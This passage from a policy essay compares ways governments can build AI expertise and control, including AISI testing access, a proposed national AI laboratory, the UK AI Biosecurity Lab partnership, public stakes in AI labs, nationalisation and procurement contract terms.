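In autumn 2026 AISI lost this access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the official reason was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request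 to three models launched on 22 September and notes that Anthropic had withheld models from AISI twice in a month. The other case was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

By 11 October the White House had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The two news reports were 17 days apart, but AISI probably lacked access to Anthropic's models for longer because of Mythos 5.1. AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model again by 10 November.

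The episode added to existing doubts about the institute. Taylor (2026) asks in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. Parliament could require any company that sells a model in Britain to let AISI test it first. That would probably work for ordinary products, though some companies might launch later in Britain. It wouldn't have helped with Mythos 5.1, which wasn't on sale in Britain. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

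Losing early access to models damages AISI's work on national security much more than it damages Britain's ability to buy sensibly. A department deciding whether to buy a model can test it once it goes on sale, with a delay of a few weeks. But criminals can use a public model from the day it comes out, so a government that wants to fix its weak points before then needs early access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. Several other national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's accreditation service then certify private firms to do the testing. This would give British buyers more testers to choose from. It would also link testing more closely to purchasing, which is useful because AISI's results protect a department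 only if the department acts on them.

### A dedicated laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory within two years. The lab would be a federally funded research and development center. Its staff would study how to measure what AI models can do, look for security flaws, help develop international standards and advise on export controls. They would also help write purchasing guidelines for federal agencies.

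The Federation describes two possible sizes for the laboratory. The smaller, a prototype called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could start sooner but couldn't cover everything Commerce has to do. The Federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which costs about $130 million a year. A laboratory of that size could also take the lead on international standards.

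Neither version would train a frontier model, so the government would still have to buy its AI, though this design would give it more expertise than a testing office does, and probably better-paid experts. An FFRDC isn't a regulator either, so companies could withhold unreleased models from it, as they did from AISI, unless Congress gave it a right to access them.

Oversight is a weak point in the proposal. The Federation wants an expanded CAISI to supervise the laboratory, but CAISI has since lost its director, changed its name again and stopped publishing its research. Commerce would have to rebuild that office before it could sponsor the laboratory competently. That would delay a project that already needs 12 to 18 months from public notice to full operation, judging by a centre that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2008 and 2009.

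The Federation acknowledges some past problems with FFRDCs. After complaints about how it managed its centres, the Energy Department supervised them more closely, and people then complained of micromanagement. Critics have also accused agencies of renewing operating contracts without seriously considering alternatives, and centres of drifting from their original missions.

A more serious problem is that the laboratory would look for dangerous flaws in American models while helping Commerce sell them abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar pair of duties and hid safety findings to protect the industry. Commerce could reduce this risk by requiring the laboratory to publish its test results on a fixed schedule, whatever their effect on exports.

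### A partnership with conditions

In a partnership, the state contributes something companies want, such as money, chips, data or a site, and sets conditions in return. The companies keep their businesses and their profits.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes a very large joint project between governments and companies. The United States and its allies would combine frontier training runs at highly secure sites. They would start with a pilot, gradually increase the investment if it went well, then bring in the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this would be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by large technology companies or a single state.

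Companies would join mainly to get chips and share costs. Belfield cites estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's, draw about 5 gigawatts, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He argues that almost no company could pay for that by itself. But the leading companies are at least trying, and Anthropic alone has $630 billion in computing commitments, so governments would probably have to rely more on their control of chip exports and less on their money.

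The September request to withhold models raises doubt about the allied part of the plan, because the White House was unwilling to let Britain, one of its closest allies, even test new American models before the US government had tested them. An ally that paid into a US-led project would want access that a later president couldn't easily withdraw, and even a treaty would not fully guarantee that. Merging in the remaining projects would also leave a single Western project, with the dangers of concentrated power that Forethought describes. The pilot avoids most of these problems because it leaves the other labs independent.

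Britain is trying something much smaller. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use frontier models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the contributions:

| Contributor | What it gives |
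|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, plus access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to models |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI and biology company | Access to its specialised models and expertise |

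The companies are offering their nominal two-thirds of this as credits and access instead of cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). If serving a model costs them 23% of the price, the share estimated earlier for Anthropic, £200 million of credits would cost about £46 million to provide, and the government would bear more than two-thirds of the real cost. The deal is still good for the biosecurity lab, which would otherwise have to pay the normal price for the same service.

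The Cabinet Office doesn't say what conditions the companies must meet, how long the access will last, or what happens if Washington asks the companies to withhold a model again. Researchers could spend two years building tools around models they might then lose or have to buy at full price. The lab also plans to work on biological risks that AI makes worse, and its staff might hesitate to criticise a company that supplies their models. This conflict of interest should be small at first, since the lab will start with detection and medicines, and AISI does most of the testing of companies' models.

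### Public shares in the labs

In early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked to meet him. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman said he couldn't support 50% but wanted the public to own some equity. President Trump confirmed the same week that he was interested too. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund for American households.

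Sanders published the text of his bill on 18 June. It would tax AI companies to create a sovereign wealth fund that would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same.

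There doesn't seem to have been a deal since. One obstacle may be the law. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for the plan. The government did get a 10% stake in the chip company Intel in 2025, but Intel was struggling and needed help.

At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's title, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $330 for each American household. The yearly income from those shares would be far smaller. These plans are mainly about sharing wealth. A 5% stake wouldn't give the government any control over how OpenAI trains or tests its models, because other shareholders can easily outvote an ordinary shareholder with 5%.

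A stake could make the government less willing to enforce safety rules. If delaying a model for more testing cut OpenAI's value by 2%, or $17 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $850 million, while one with a 50% stake would lose $8.5 billion. The government would also be buying AI from a company it partly owned, which would be unfair to rivals.

A "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions without a large financial stake, would suit safety better. The US government got one in 2025 when a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel, and can use it to block some plant closures. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government veto a sale of the model weights or a cut to security. But a government could misuse the veto to get its way in an unrelated dispute, so the law should list exactly which decisions the veto covers.

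### Would the staff leave a nationalised lab?

Ackerman wants the state to take over AI companies because he considers the technology a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't be in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute analyst Adam Thierer replies that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control, always with the same arguments. Thierer's point is a fair warning against panic, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong this time.

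Nationalisation would be expensive, since the American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Buying OpenAI at $850 billion would cost as much as 24 years of running the state frontier developer estimated earlier, though the government would also get OpenAI's revenue. The president would probably need Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it.

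The government might then find that it had bought a lab whose key researchers had left. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues this in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. Frontier labs have no recipe that new managers could follow, as steel mills do, and depend on what a small number of researchers know. Many of those researchers are already rich, care about the lab's mission, and could join a rival at any time. Hiring stars isn't enough to replace a team that works well together, as Meta found after offering some researchers tens of millions of dollars.

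He illustrates this with an invented scenario in which the government forces a lab to retrain its model so that it no longer refuses requests. Staff stop working late and start writing everything down to protect themselves. Three or four important people leave within a month, and reorganising their teams slows everyone else. Investors get nervous, so the lab struggles to pay for the computing it has promised to buy. The government bails it out in return for board seats and more classified work, which requires security clearances and divides the staff. In the end the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

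Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply, but some steps in this story look doubtful. jhallard expects investors and customers to react badly to the mere threat of coercion. The Pentagon threatened and blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, but by the third quarter the company's revenue was running at nearly five times its February rate. This is only a partial test, because Anthropic refused to comply and a court blocked most of the penalties, so staff who might have resigned over a forced retraining had no reason to.

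The argument also assumes that rival labs are free to hire the people who leave. If the government took over every leading American lab at once, anyone who quit would have to move abroad, start again or leave the field. Many could afford to, but fewer would probably do it. This reply has a serious drawback, though, because it requires the single national project that Forethought warns against.

A government that nationalised a lab could keep more of its staff by changing as little as possible. It could own the lab and hire the existing company to run it with the same managers and pay, much as contractors run the national laboratories. Departures should also matter less as AI does more of the research, and a nationalised lab, unlike a new state laboratory, would start with its own best internal models.

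Some supporters of nationalisation might not mind if the lab slowed down, and someone who thinks AI is moving dangerously fast could even welcome it, provided that no reckless competitor took the lead. jhallard's argument is most persuasive against coercing one lab to get the best military AI, and much less persuasive against taking over the industry to slow it down.

Washington has since gained some control without owning anything. In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies and agencies could use new frontier models, in a story reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that it approves releases. The September request about AISI followed, and on 9 October a presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents.

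This approach costs the government little and keeps the labs' staff in place. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August and hadn't published it by September. When officials rely on informal requests and unpublished rules, legislators and courts have little to review, and a company can't tell whether it is free to refuse.

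### How do the four designs compare?

The cost figures come from the estimates above and in earlier sections. Most of the other entries are judgements.

| | Informed buyer | Dedicated laboratory | Partnership | State ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $110 million a year, plus licences | From tens of millions to about $130 million a year, plus licences | £100 million for the UK lab, perhaps hundreds of billions for an allied project | Nothing for donated shares, about $850 billion to buy OpenAI |
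| People | Needs 100 to 200 specialists on public pay | Needs dozens to hundreds, with freer pay | Companies keep their staff, and the state needs some to check them | The state inherits the staff but may lose the best |
| Speed | Weeks, once a model is on sale and approved | 12 to 18 months to set up | Quick if companies give credits, years for an allied project | Slow to arrange, and a takeover could delay research |
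| Accountability | Good for purchases, weak for training | Depends on a competent sponsor and published results | Depends on the conditions | A small stake adds little, while full ownership gives the state control and more power to hide mistakes |
| Safety priorities | The buyer can refuse a model but can't change how a lab works | Independent research, but at risk from a duty to promote exports | Conditions can protect safety work if somebody enforces them | The state can order caution or haste, and profits from growth |

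A government can combine these designs. A partnership or a stake in a company works badly unless the government has people who can tell whether the company is keeping its promises, so it should probably become an informed buyer before it tries either.

### Which contract terms would help?

Any government that buys AI or forms a partnership can write better contracts. Five terms would deal with many of the problems in the Pentagon's experience, and some of them protect the supplier's safety work as well as the government's control:

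- **Audit.** Inspectors with security clearances can see the supplier's test results, incident reports and records of changes to the model. The right covers first-time suppliers too, and the legislature's auditors share it.
- **Exit.** If either side ends the contract, the supplier keeps the service running for 12 months. The Pentagon needed about seven to replace Claude. The original usage restrictions stay in force during that time.
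- **Several suppliers.** The agency keeps at least two companies' models approved and in real use on each important network.
- **Government-hosted copies.** The agency can run an installed version on its own machines after the contract ends, for perhaps two years. It keeps usage logs that an independent inspector can read, because the supplier can no longer see misuse.
- **Protected safety budgets.** A fixed share of the price pays for named safety tests and research. Neither side can move the money to product work without the consent of an outside body such as AISI.

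Each term has limits. If each of two suppliers had an independent 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. But if a British agency used two American suppliers, a single order from the US government could remove both, so the chance of losing both would be close to the chance of losing one. A hosted copy would, in practice, remain usable after such an order, but jhallard expects a model to fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months. The copy would therefore keep essential services running while the agency finds something better.

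An agency can also pay a company $10 million for safety research and get no additional research, because the company can cut its own safety spending by the same amount. The agency could prevent this by paying outside researchers, or by requiring the company to report its total safety spending each year and keep it above an agreed level.

The bigger difficulty is getting a supplier to agree. A licence bill of $1 billion a year, the earlier estimate for light use by two million employees, would be only about 1.5% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, and most governments would spend far less. Governments would have more influence if several bought together on the same terms and asked before their staff depended on the product.
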